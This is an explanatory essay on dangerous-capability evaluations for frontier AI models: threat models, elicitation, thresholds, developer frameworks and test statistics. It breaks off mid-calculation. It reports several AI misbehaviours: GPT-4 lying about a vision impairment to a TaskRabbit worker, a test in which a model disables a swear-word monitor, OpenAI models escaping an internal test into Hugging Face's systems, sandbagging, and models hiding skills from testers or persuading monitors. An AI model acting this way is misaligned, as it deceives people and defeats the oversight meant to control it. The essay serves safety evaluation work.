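# Dangerous-capability evaluations as an early warning before frontier AI models are deployed

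## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and what they should warn of

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating the research that produces the next AI models. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, often with help from outside organisations. The main purpose is to warn the people in charge of a model that it is close to having a dangerous ability, while they can still add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. In practice, the warning needs to come before deployment, the point at which a developer makes a model available for use.

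The tests concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model does many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems did one job each. It gains these abilities through training rather than being programmed by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers feed very large amounts of data through a neural network, a web of simple computing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The developers choose the data and the algorithm, but they find out what the finished model can do largely by trying it.

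### Why abilities are hard to predict

Overall performance improves steadily with larger models and more computing power, so developers can extend the trend line to predict the overall performance of a model they have not yet built. But according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), nobody can determine in advance which specific abilities will appear, or when. Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

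Researchers also dispute how suddenly these capabilities appear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jump may come from how researchers score models. In a hypothetical task with ten steps, all of which must be right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand tries (0.5 to the tenth power). At 90% per step it completes the task about 35% of the time, and at 99% per step, about 90% of the time. Gradual improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden jump when only the whole task is scored.

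A developer that measures the individual steps of a task therefore has a better chance of seeing the ability coming. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several attempts at such forecasts and concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable. This is only partly reassuring for weapons, because a weapon with nine of its ten steps right does not work. Even if a model improves gradually at the steps, the weapon goes abruptly from useless to useful for the person who wants to use it.

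A model's abilities also keep growing after training ends. Many months after GPT-3 was built, researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that more recent gains have come increasingly from extra training after the main run and from extra computing power at the time of use, so the size of the main training run is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it was.

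### How these tests differ from benchmarks and alignment evaluations

An ordinary benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of problems. In 2023, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected that benchmarks typically measure short, self-contained tasks such as multiple-choice questions, while the risk depends on what AI systems do in real environments. For example, a model may know every fact in a virology exam and still be unable to help a beginner whose cell culture has died.

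Benchmarks are still useful as a first filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes what large developers do in practice, lists three kinds of assessment, from the least to the most resource-intensive. The first compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. If the new model is no better, the developer can usually stop there. The second, a bottleneck assessment, tests one ability, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe is a bottleneck for attackers. The third, a threat simulation, has people carry out a harmless version of a long sequence of steps in an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the groups is the uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have.

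An alignment evaluation, by contrast, tests how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model could write working malware, and an alignment evaluation whether it would write some for a stranger who asked. The term "safety eval" can mislead, because Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses it for a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and expressly not for a test of specific capabilities. A good score on such a test does not measure what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

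In the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), Beth Barnes gave a practical reason for testing capability first: alignment was not yet good enough to contribute much to keeping models safe. Refusals did little to impede the testers, and Barnes would not have trusted refusals much even if they had. But the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities works only while it lacks them. In a later podcast, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes expected that the case for safety might one day have to rely on tests of alignment, or of developers' control over their models.

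### From GPT-4 to the first batteries of tests

Barnes led ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The team later became METR. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the team test it for self-proliferation, a model's ability to obtain resources and keep copies of itself running without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then investigated whether this program, on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs.

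In one task that became famous, the model needed a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers helped a good deal, so the episode shows less about what the model could do on its own than its fame suggests. According to Barnes, a human operated the web browser on the model's instructions, and testers sometimes picked the best of several outputs or corrected its errors, to find out whether it would succeed if somebody later fixed those weaknesses. Even with this help, the model mostly failed. In one phishing attempt, it planned to send the email before building the website that the email linked to.

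The versions of GPT-4 that ARC Evals tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), dated 17 March, also covers tests of Anthropic's model Claude. Barnes wrote at the time that the team did not think current systems were capable enough to pose very large risks, though that could change quickly. But the team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on the task) and never had the final version, which had a longer memory for text and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the released model would need both fine-tuning and tests of the final version. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often still get limited access, limited information and little time.

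Two months after GPT-4's release, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities turned this kind of test into a general scheme. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or comparable political disruption, and lists nine capabilities that could contribute to it.

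| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in computer systems, exploit them and avoid detection |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, keep them consistent and pass as a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs and get them to act against their normal judgement |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor could gain and use influence among many others |
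| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans of many dependent steps and adapt them to surprises |
| AI development | Build new AI systems or make existing ones more dangerous |
| Situational awareness | Distinguish training, testing and real use, and know facts about itself |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its environment, earn money and run many other AI systems |

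The list includes both abilities that do damage directly and abilities that would help a model evade oversight, and does not rank them. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst cases to combine several of these abilities, and pointed out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply any the model lacks. A developer that tests each ability separately, and passes the model on each, may therefore still miss a danger.

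In their workflow, developers test a model throughout its development and deployment. Before a large training run, they study smaller models and forecast the results. During the run they test at intervals, and a bad enough result is a reason to pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before deployment, outside researchers and auditors also test the model, and the findings inform the decision on whether to release it and with what restrictions. After deployment, the developer keeps monitoring the model and tests it again when updating it or giving it new tools. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a shorter summary of the scheme, gave it the name that is still used.

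The central rule is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its makers did not intend. The rule still allows deployment, but the developer must show very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour, so the burden of proof does not fall on critics to show that a disaster is likely. Because it allows deployment on these terms, the rule is defensible even if it overstates the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments do not directly measure risk, and a would-be poisoner needs materials and equipment as well as instructions.

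Google DeepMind put much of this into practice in 2024, when Mary Phuong and colleagues published the first set of tests to cover several of these areas and ran it on the Gemini 1.0 models. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) described the set's four areas. For cybersecurity, the model attempted hacking puzzles of the kind people use for training. For persuasion, it talked with human participants and tried to win their trust, deceive them or talk them into acting against their own interest. For self-proliferation, its tasks included building a product that people would pay for, alongside some tests of machine-learning research. For self-reasoning, it had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words, so it could succeed only by noticing the monitor and disabling it.

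Phuong reported a trend more than an alarm. The tests were "definitely not at the threshold" at which a high score would justify drastic action. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra within about three months, scored some 20% higher on most of them, and a few weeks of effort to raise the scores added roughly another 30%. These models are now long out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger level. These developers strengthened their safeguards as a precaution.

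### Six links in a chain

Such a warning depends on a threat model, a test task, elicitation, a score, a threshold and a response, in that order. An invented example shows how they connect.

Suppose a developer fears that its next model could let a person with no hacking skill shut off a town's water. The developer first writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could use a capability to cause harm and how. In this case, an angry resident finds the waterworks' remote login page, gets past it and works out which commands stop the pumps. Security experts judge that almost no one today can get past the login page and that the other steps are easy, so the test task is to get past the login page. Engineers build a copy of the waterworks' network, cut off from the internet, and instruct the model to break in.

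The team then moves to elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. They use a version without the usual refusal training and build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model gets in on 12 of 50 runs, a score of 24%. Before testing, the developer had set two levels in its safety framework, the published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. The capability threshold is 50%, where the developer would judge the model dangerous without further safeguards. The warning threshold is 20%, where it would start to act. The gap between the two is its safety buffer. Because the score is over 20%, the developer delays the release while engineers build filters and monitoring for this kind of attack.

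A break in any one link can stop the warning. The real attacker might phone an employee and persuade them to reveal a password, an attack that the model could script very well but nobody thought to test. The copy might have a stricter login page than the real waterworks. The team might test the public version of the model, which refuses, and record the refusal as inability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a more common form of the same fault, in which evaluators give the model fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than later users will have. Even an accurate score can mislead. With a 24% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 94% chance of getting in at least once, yet the result would not have triggered a warning if the threshold were 60%. And even if every earlier link holds, management can still release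 the model on schedule because a competitor has just released one.

Each of these failures produces the same result as a harmless model would. Errors that overstate the danger are at least noticeable. If the copied login page is too easy, the developer gets a false alarm and loses some weeks, but can find the mistake.

### Before which deployment?

"Before deployment" usually means before the public can use the model. Internal deployment means that the developer uses the model inside the company before, or without, releasing it publicly. When the attacker is an outsider, as in the waterworks example, the danger comes mainly with public release, unless somebody steals the model first. For self-proliferation or AI that speeds up AI research, the danger can begin when the company's engineers put the model to work on its code and computers. Barnes argued in 2023 that internal deployment could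 be almost as risky as deployment to everyone, and wanted developers to pass an evaluation before building a much larger model. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of a coding assistant that plants subtle flaws in the software its developers are writing.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before public release, although much of the risk depends on how developers use models internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". One exception, cited in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), is a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before it used Claude Mythos Preview internally. The review included a check for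 sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

Some models never reach the public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses an unreleased Anthropic model, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Testing only before public launches would not have covered Model 2.

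## Choosing which capabilities to test, and in what order

Most of what a frontier model can do is harmless, and good tests are expensive, so a developer has to choose which capabilities to test. A threat model gives the developer a basis for that choice and for interpreting the scores. For example, a score of 60% on a chemistry exam is alarming only if somebody has worked out what a person could do with that chemistry.

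### From a threat model to a test

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses gates and ladders to describe the problem. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is what the actor needs to reach it, such as money, materials, skilled staff or an audience. A state already has most of these, a lone novice has few, and an AI model can supply some of what is missing. The developer therefore lists the steps to the harm, crosses off those the actor can already manage and those no model could help with, and tests the model on the rest.

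A simple calculation shows why the choice of step matters so much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose experts estimate a novice's chance of completing each stage, having completed the one before, at 90%, 30%, 5%, 20% and 50% (invented figures). The novice's overall chance of success is then 0.135%, or about one in 740. A model that raised the chance at ideation to 100% would raise the total only to 0.15%, because novices can mostly manage that stage already. A model that raised the chance at magnification from 5% to 50% would raise the total tenfold, to 1.35%. The developer should therefore focus on testing help with magnification and worry much less about fluent answers on ideation.

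*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a six-step procedure and applies it to cyberattacks. Researchers choose plausible pathways, break them into measurable steps and put a number on each step, using benchmarks, uplift studies and reports of real incidents. These numbers may be wrong, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If five estimates are each too high by a factor of two, their product is too high by a factor of 32. The method is therefore better at finding the bottleneck than at estimating the chance of a disaster.

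A test must also closely match the step it is meant to measure. Writing a laboratory protocol and carrying it out, for example, are separate steps. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had much better odds of writing a workable protocol than people with only the internet. But a trial in a real laboratory, with models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

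The bottleneck also depends on the actor, so one kind of weapon may need several threat models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that can help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that can help a well-funded team develop new ones. For that team, the bottleneck is the scarce expertise of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Testing how well a model helps beginners with laboratory mistakes would reveal little about whether it could replace such a specialist.

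Cyberattack tests need a similar division. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that helps a human hacker from one that runs the whole attack. It assesses help to a human with hacking puzzles that each require particular technical skills, and autonomous attack with 32 simulated environments in which the model has to find a weakness and exploit it. However, no human takes part in the puzzles, so they measure the model's own skill and give only indirect evidence of how much it would help a person.

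Uplift also depends on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI measures how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best models of 2023. Keeping the baseline fixed matters because, if a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, five small improvements could add up to a dangerous one without any single comparison looking alarming.

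Some developers leave out the step-by-step account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 10% for its use and publication of risk models. The company said it was worried that a model might help people with weapons more than an internet search would, but it did not explain how this help would lead to an attack. Without that account, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's tests cover the step that matters.

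### Criteria for priority

OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk meets five conditions. There must be an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

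These conditions decide what goes on the list, but not what comes first. Five questions help with the order:

- How severe is the harm?
- How near are models to the ability?
- Can the harm begin before public release?
- Does the ability strengthen other dangerous abilities?
- Does a valid test exist?

The most severe risks are often not the nearest. A nuclear weapon could kill a vast number of people, yet OpenAI keeps nuclear risks in a lower tier. It points out that building a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the problem without access to classified information.

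The table below is a worked example. The scores run from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and are judgements that a reader could reasonably dispute.

| Capability | Severity | Nearness | Harm before release | Strengthens others | Valid test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Strategic planning | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
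| Self-proliferation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Persuasion | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Cyberattack gets full marks for nearness because OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It gets full marks for harm before release because in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Weapons score low in that column because the attacker is usually an outsider. Strategic planning, the ability to pursue a distant goal through many steps while other people react, has the weakest tests of the six.

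The order below the top two depends on the weights. If severity and nearness count double, self-improvement and cyberattack stay tied at 18, and biological and chemical weapons come third with 16. If the double weight goes instead to harm before release and to whether a capability strengthens others, self-improvement leads with 19, strategic planning comes third with 17, and weapons drop to 12, tied with persuasion. Totals alone should not decide what to test, because they can rank weapons that could cause a pandemic no higher than propaganda. A capability that could cause severe enough harm should be tested even if its other scores are low.

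A low score in the column for valid tests means a capability is harder to test now, but it is also a reason to spend money on building a good test. Reversing the scores in that column, so that 1 becomes 3, raises strategic planning to 13, tied with self-improvement at the top. A developer that ranked capabilities only by how well it could measure them would keep improving its hacking tests and never develop one for strategic planning. OpenAI partly guards against this with a second tier, its Research Categories, for dangers that need better threat models or tests before it can track them.

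### Self-improvement first, or weapons first?

The main argument for testing for self-improvement first is that it makes all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". Google treats automated AI research as a risk factor in several pathways to harm.

Faster progress would also weaken the warning system. OpenAI sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Suppose a developer's safety buffer for biological weapons allows six months to build safeguards. If progress became five times as fast, that buffer would last about five weeks, and the warning would come too late even if the biological test still worked perfectly.

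Unlike the use of a weapon, self-improvement can happen without anyone intending harm. A company only has to use its best model to build the next one, which AI companies want to do anyway. Self-improvement can therefore matter long before the public gets access to the model.

Strategic planning belongs with self-improvement because it can let a model combine separate skills into a campaign. OpenAI's closest category, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Planning can also matter inside the company developing the model. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that are capable of subterfuge and that people rely on heavily for important work. Its main near-term concern is models that work inside AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their own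 safety.

The argument for testing weapons and cyberattack capabilities first is that self-improvement does harm only by producing models that are better at something else, and a developer that tests weapons and hacking well will catch much of that. These tests also give more useful warnings. A developer that learns its model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen knows which requests to block and which laboratory suppliers to talk to, whereas a warning that a model can do AI research mostly means that everything will speed up.

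Cyberattack capability is also unusually easy to test because, as CSIS points out, the whole operation takes place on computers and success is easy to check. The measures for self-improvement are less clear. One of Anthropic's two tests for crossing its threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation rather than more staff or computing power, and those causes are hard to separate. Google's lower threshold requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and that progress has sped up substantially as a result. By then the acceleration has already happened, so a developer who wants a warning needs an earlier sign.

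A developer can test for more than one kind of dangerous capability, and it makes sense to order the tests by when each harm could begin. Tests of self-improvement and planning should come before the company's own staff start to rely on the model. Cyberattack tests should also come before internal use, because a model that can hack threatens the company's own systems before release and outsiders afterward. Tests of whether the model can help with weapons can come later, as long as they finish before public release and the company keeps the model safe from theft.

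The April 2026 version of Google's framework does not follow this order for cyberattacks. It treats them purely as a danger from people who misuse the model, so it requires safeguards against them only before external release. The break-in at Hugging Face three months later suggests that waiting until then is too late.

### What the frameworks cover

Most developers have put weapons and hacking first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threats in twelve companies' frameworks. All but Cohere's cover biological weapons in some form, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Only six name automated AI research. These frameworks change often, and those of three of the largest developers now differ considerably.

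The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, starts from a wider list. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes each danger by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes it possible. It then sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model may cross. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model passes the red line, its makers must not develop or deploy it further until they have reduced the risk.

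| Domain | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Yes | Yes, two thresholds | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Yes | No threshold | No |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Yes | No threshold | Yes |
| Self-improvement | Tracked | Yes | Yes | In name |
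| Strategic planning | Research category, as long-range autonomy | No separate level | No separate threshold | No separate area |
| Self-proliferation | Research category | No separate level | No separate threshold | Yes |
| Evading oversight | Research categories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Dropped | Exploratory | No threshold | Yes |

Tests with similar names can measure different things. The Shanghai list includes "uncontrolled AI R&D", but the 2025 evaluation tested whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. In the 2026 update, Liu and colleagues added a study of how agents pick up unsafe habits as they expand their own memory and tools. Neither measures how well a model can do AI research, so the Shanghai framework is the only one of the four that doesn't cover self-improvement, even though its list has an entry that sounds like it.

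A developer may take a danger seriously even if it has set no threshold for it. Anthropic, for example, treats its four thresholds as the minimum that its risk reports must cover. But setting a threshold in advance commits a company to noticing a particular result and makes that result harder to dismiss afterwards.

Lists also become outdated quickly. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed its yellow line for cyberattack. Fourteen months later, OpenAI placed Astra at the highest cyber level in its own framework. The two organisations used different models and thresholds, so the results do not show a trend, but a developer that had given cyberattack a low priority in 2025 and never revised it would have had a badly outdated list.

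### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion. The highest level in that category was a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. In April 2025 the company removed the category, arguing that many of the problems need solutions across society and that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

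Fortune (2025) reported that critics noticed the removal at once. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not accept this as an excuse for OpenAI to stop tracking it. His objection seems right, since society also has to defend itself against pandemics and OpenAI still tests for biological weapons. But the argument about severity is stronger, because false beliefs usually do their damage slowly and people have some chance to correct them.

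Google instead added "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, meaning the use of a model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a company representative on a new set of tests with human participants. The 2026 version of Google's framework still calls the category exploratory and recommends against costly security measures because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. Among the twelve companies in METR's survey, only Google and Nvidia explicitly list persuasion or manipulation.

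Models can change minds in conversation. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that most of the models it tested crossed its yellow line for persuasion because they influenced people effectively. In a 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested ten newer models, this time measuring how far one model could shift another's stated opinions. The newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations. The researchers also trained models to resist manipulation, which cut the shift in opinion by up to 62% without harming general abilities.

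The 2026 result matters most where one AI system supervises another, because a persuasive model might convince its monitor to approve something the monitor should block. It is weaker evidence about people, who cannot be retrained to resist and may react quite differently from a language model. Even strong effects on people in conversation would not show that a model could change an election. CSIS notes that a model can produce propaganda at scale, but political influence also needs an audience and a way to reach it.

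It would help to split the persuasion category in two. Mass political persuasion leads to harm through a long and uncertain series of steps, and a laboratory can test only the first. Talking one employee into revealing a password leads to harm more directly, and a test can clearly measure whether it succeeds. OpenAI still covers this narrower kind of persuasion, because its definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it. A developer that drops persuasion as a category should still test this ability as part of its cyberattack tests.

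### Combinations and unforeseen threats

Testing capabilities separately can miss dangers that come from combining them. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a model that can both recognise a test and deceive. Either ability may look manageable alone, but a model with both could hide a dangerous skill from its testers and use it after release. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of capabilities. The nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023 make 36 pairs and 84 groups of three, and developers struggle to build good tests even for the nine individually.

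Threat models reduce this number, because most combinations don't lead to any particular harm, but they only help with threats that somebody has imagined. OpenAI's first condition, that somebody can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, is reasonable because nobody can test for a danger that nobody has described, but it also leaves truly new threats off the list.

A danger that a developer has foreseen can still arrive at an unexpected time. In April 2025 OpenAI warned that a model good at both hacking and long-range autonomy might get past the isolation and monitoring that keep it under control. Its framework called for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened before that stage, during a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that its monitoring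 had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools, and said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

Developers can make their tests less dependent on the list by giving the model a goal and leaving the method open. In the waterworks example, testers who asked the model only to break through the login page would never see it phone an employee, but they might if they asked it to stop the pumps by any means and put simulated staff in the test environment. Experts can also explore a model without a script, looking for abilities that nobody thought to ask about.

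The benchmark comparisons that developers use as a first filter can also serve as an alarm. Google relies partly on them to decide whether a new version of a model needs another round of dangerous-capability tests. They can catch a model that has improved in ways nobody predicted, but only if the new ability shows up in the general scores. They also don't identify the danger, so the developer still has to work out how the model could cause harm and build a test for it, and should delay the release until then.

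## Bringing out a model's full ability, and what a failed test proves

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the developer knows the model can do it. If the model fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Good elicitation makes the second explanation less likely. Without good elicitation, a developer cannot use a low score as a reason to release the model.

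### Why success proves more than failure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can put a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a test system can do at least that much, but one that fails might succeed with clearer instructions, a better tool or some extra training, and testers cannot reliably tell when they have found the best set-up. The model might also learn during the task, so if it narrowly fails at every step of an attack, a manual supplied by the attacker could be enough for it to succeed.

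A lower bound on a model's ability is useful because safeguards must at least cover what the model has already done in tests. But the bound applies only to the kind of problems tested. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a test set correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. Real attackers do not take their problems from that set, and they may find a method of attack at which the model does much better.

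### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, runs elicitation experiments, which use techniques applied after training to find out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A developer that uses these techniques poorly is in effect testing a much weaker model than the one it will release.

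The easiest technique is to write a better prompt. Testers can ask the model to plan or to split the task into parts, but sometimes they only need to state the task properly. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, retested language models on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. They noticed that its prompt didn't include an instruction to find and exploit a flaw in the program. When they added a sentence with that instruction, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

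Tools and scaffolds made an even larger difference. Part of the benchmark concerns buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits and overwrites whatever lies next to it. An attacker who chooses the extra data can sometimes take control of the program. In the original test, the model received the source code and had to answer immediately, with no room to reason, by giving a string of characters that would trigger the flaw. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%, and the benchmark's makers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

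Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Project Naptime, let the same model work more like a human researcher. The model could reason at length, browse the code, run scripts for exact calculations, inspect the running program in a debugger and check whether its answer worked. With this scaffold, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten, compared with 2% when they ran it in the original set-up. The table shows the results of their own runs.

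| Model | Original set-up, 1 attempt | Original set-up, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain came from the scaffold, since 20 attempts in the original set-up produced only partial solutions. The scaffold hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because weaker models struggle to use so many tools together. But Glazunov and Brand expected that the clearer prompt would have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo too, so this failure does not establish what it could do.

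Their work also shows that a success can mislead. On a second set of problems, GPT-4 Turbo reached 76% with 20 attempts, but some of those problems had an accidental shortcut. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score fell to 55%. Testers therefore need to read what the model did as well as its score. A success can also mislead because every problem in the benchmark contained a security flaw, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

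### More computing time

Those models are long obsolete, but testers can still make a similar mistake by stopping a model too early. They usually limit the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because every token costs money. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates how long a skilled person would need for hacking tasks on which the best models succeed 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

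A low token limit hides the most worrying abilities first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the testing company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It also gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. With the 20% warning threshold in the waterworks example, the developer of such a model would get a warning if the limit were 50 million tokens but not if it were 2 million.

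More tokens help much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with far more tokens than testers typically allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Scores barely changed on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, or on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit is already high. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

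Testers can check whether their token limit is holding down a model's score by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. All ten models that AISI tested on its hacking puzzles had curves that were still rising, even at 50 million tokens. A flat curve is better evidence that a model has reached the limit of its ability, but only for that set-up, because a different tool might raise the score further.

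Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. AISI found that hacking ability had grown about 60% faster over the past year when it measured with the higher limit than with the lower one. A developer that keeps its old limit to keep results comparable may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

### What zero successes in 50 runs means

Suppose a model breaks into a system on 1% of its attempts, and testers run it 50 times. The chance that every run fails is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the testers will probably see no successes. An attacker who then makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once, which makes a failed test followed by a break-in the most likely combination of results.

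Testers can calculate what 50 failures rule out. They look for the success rate *p* at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

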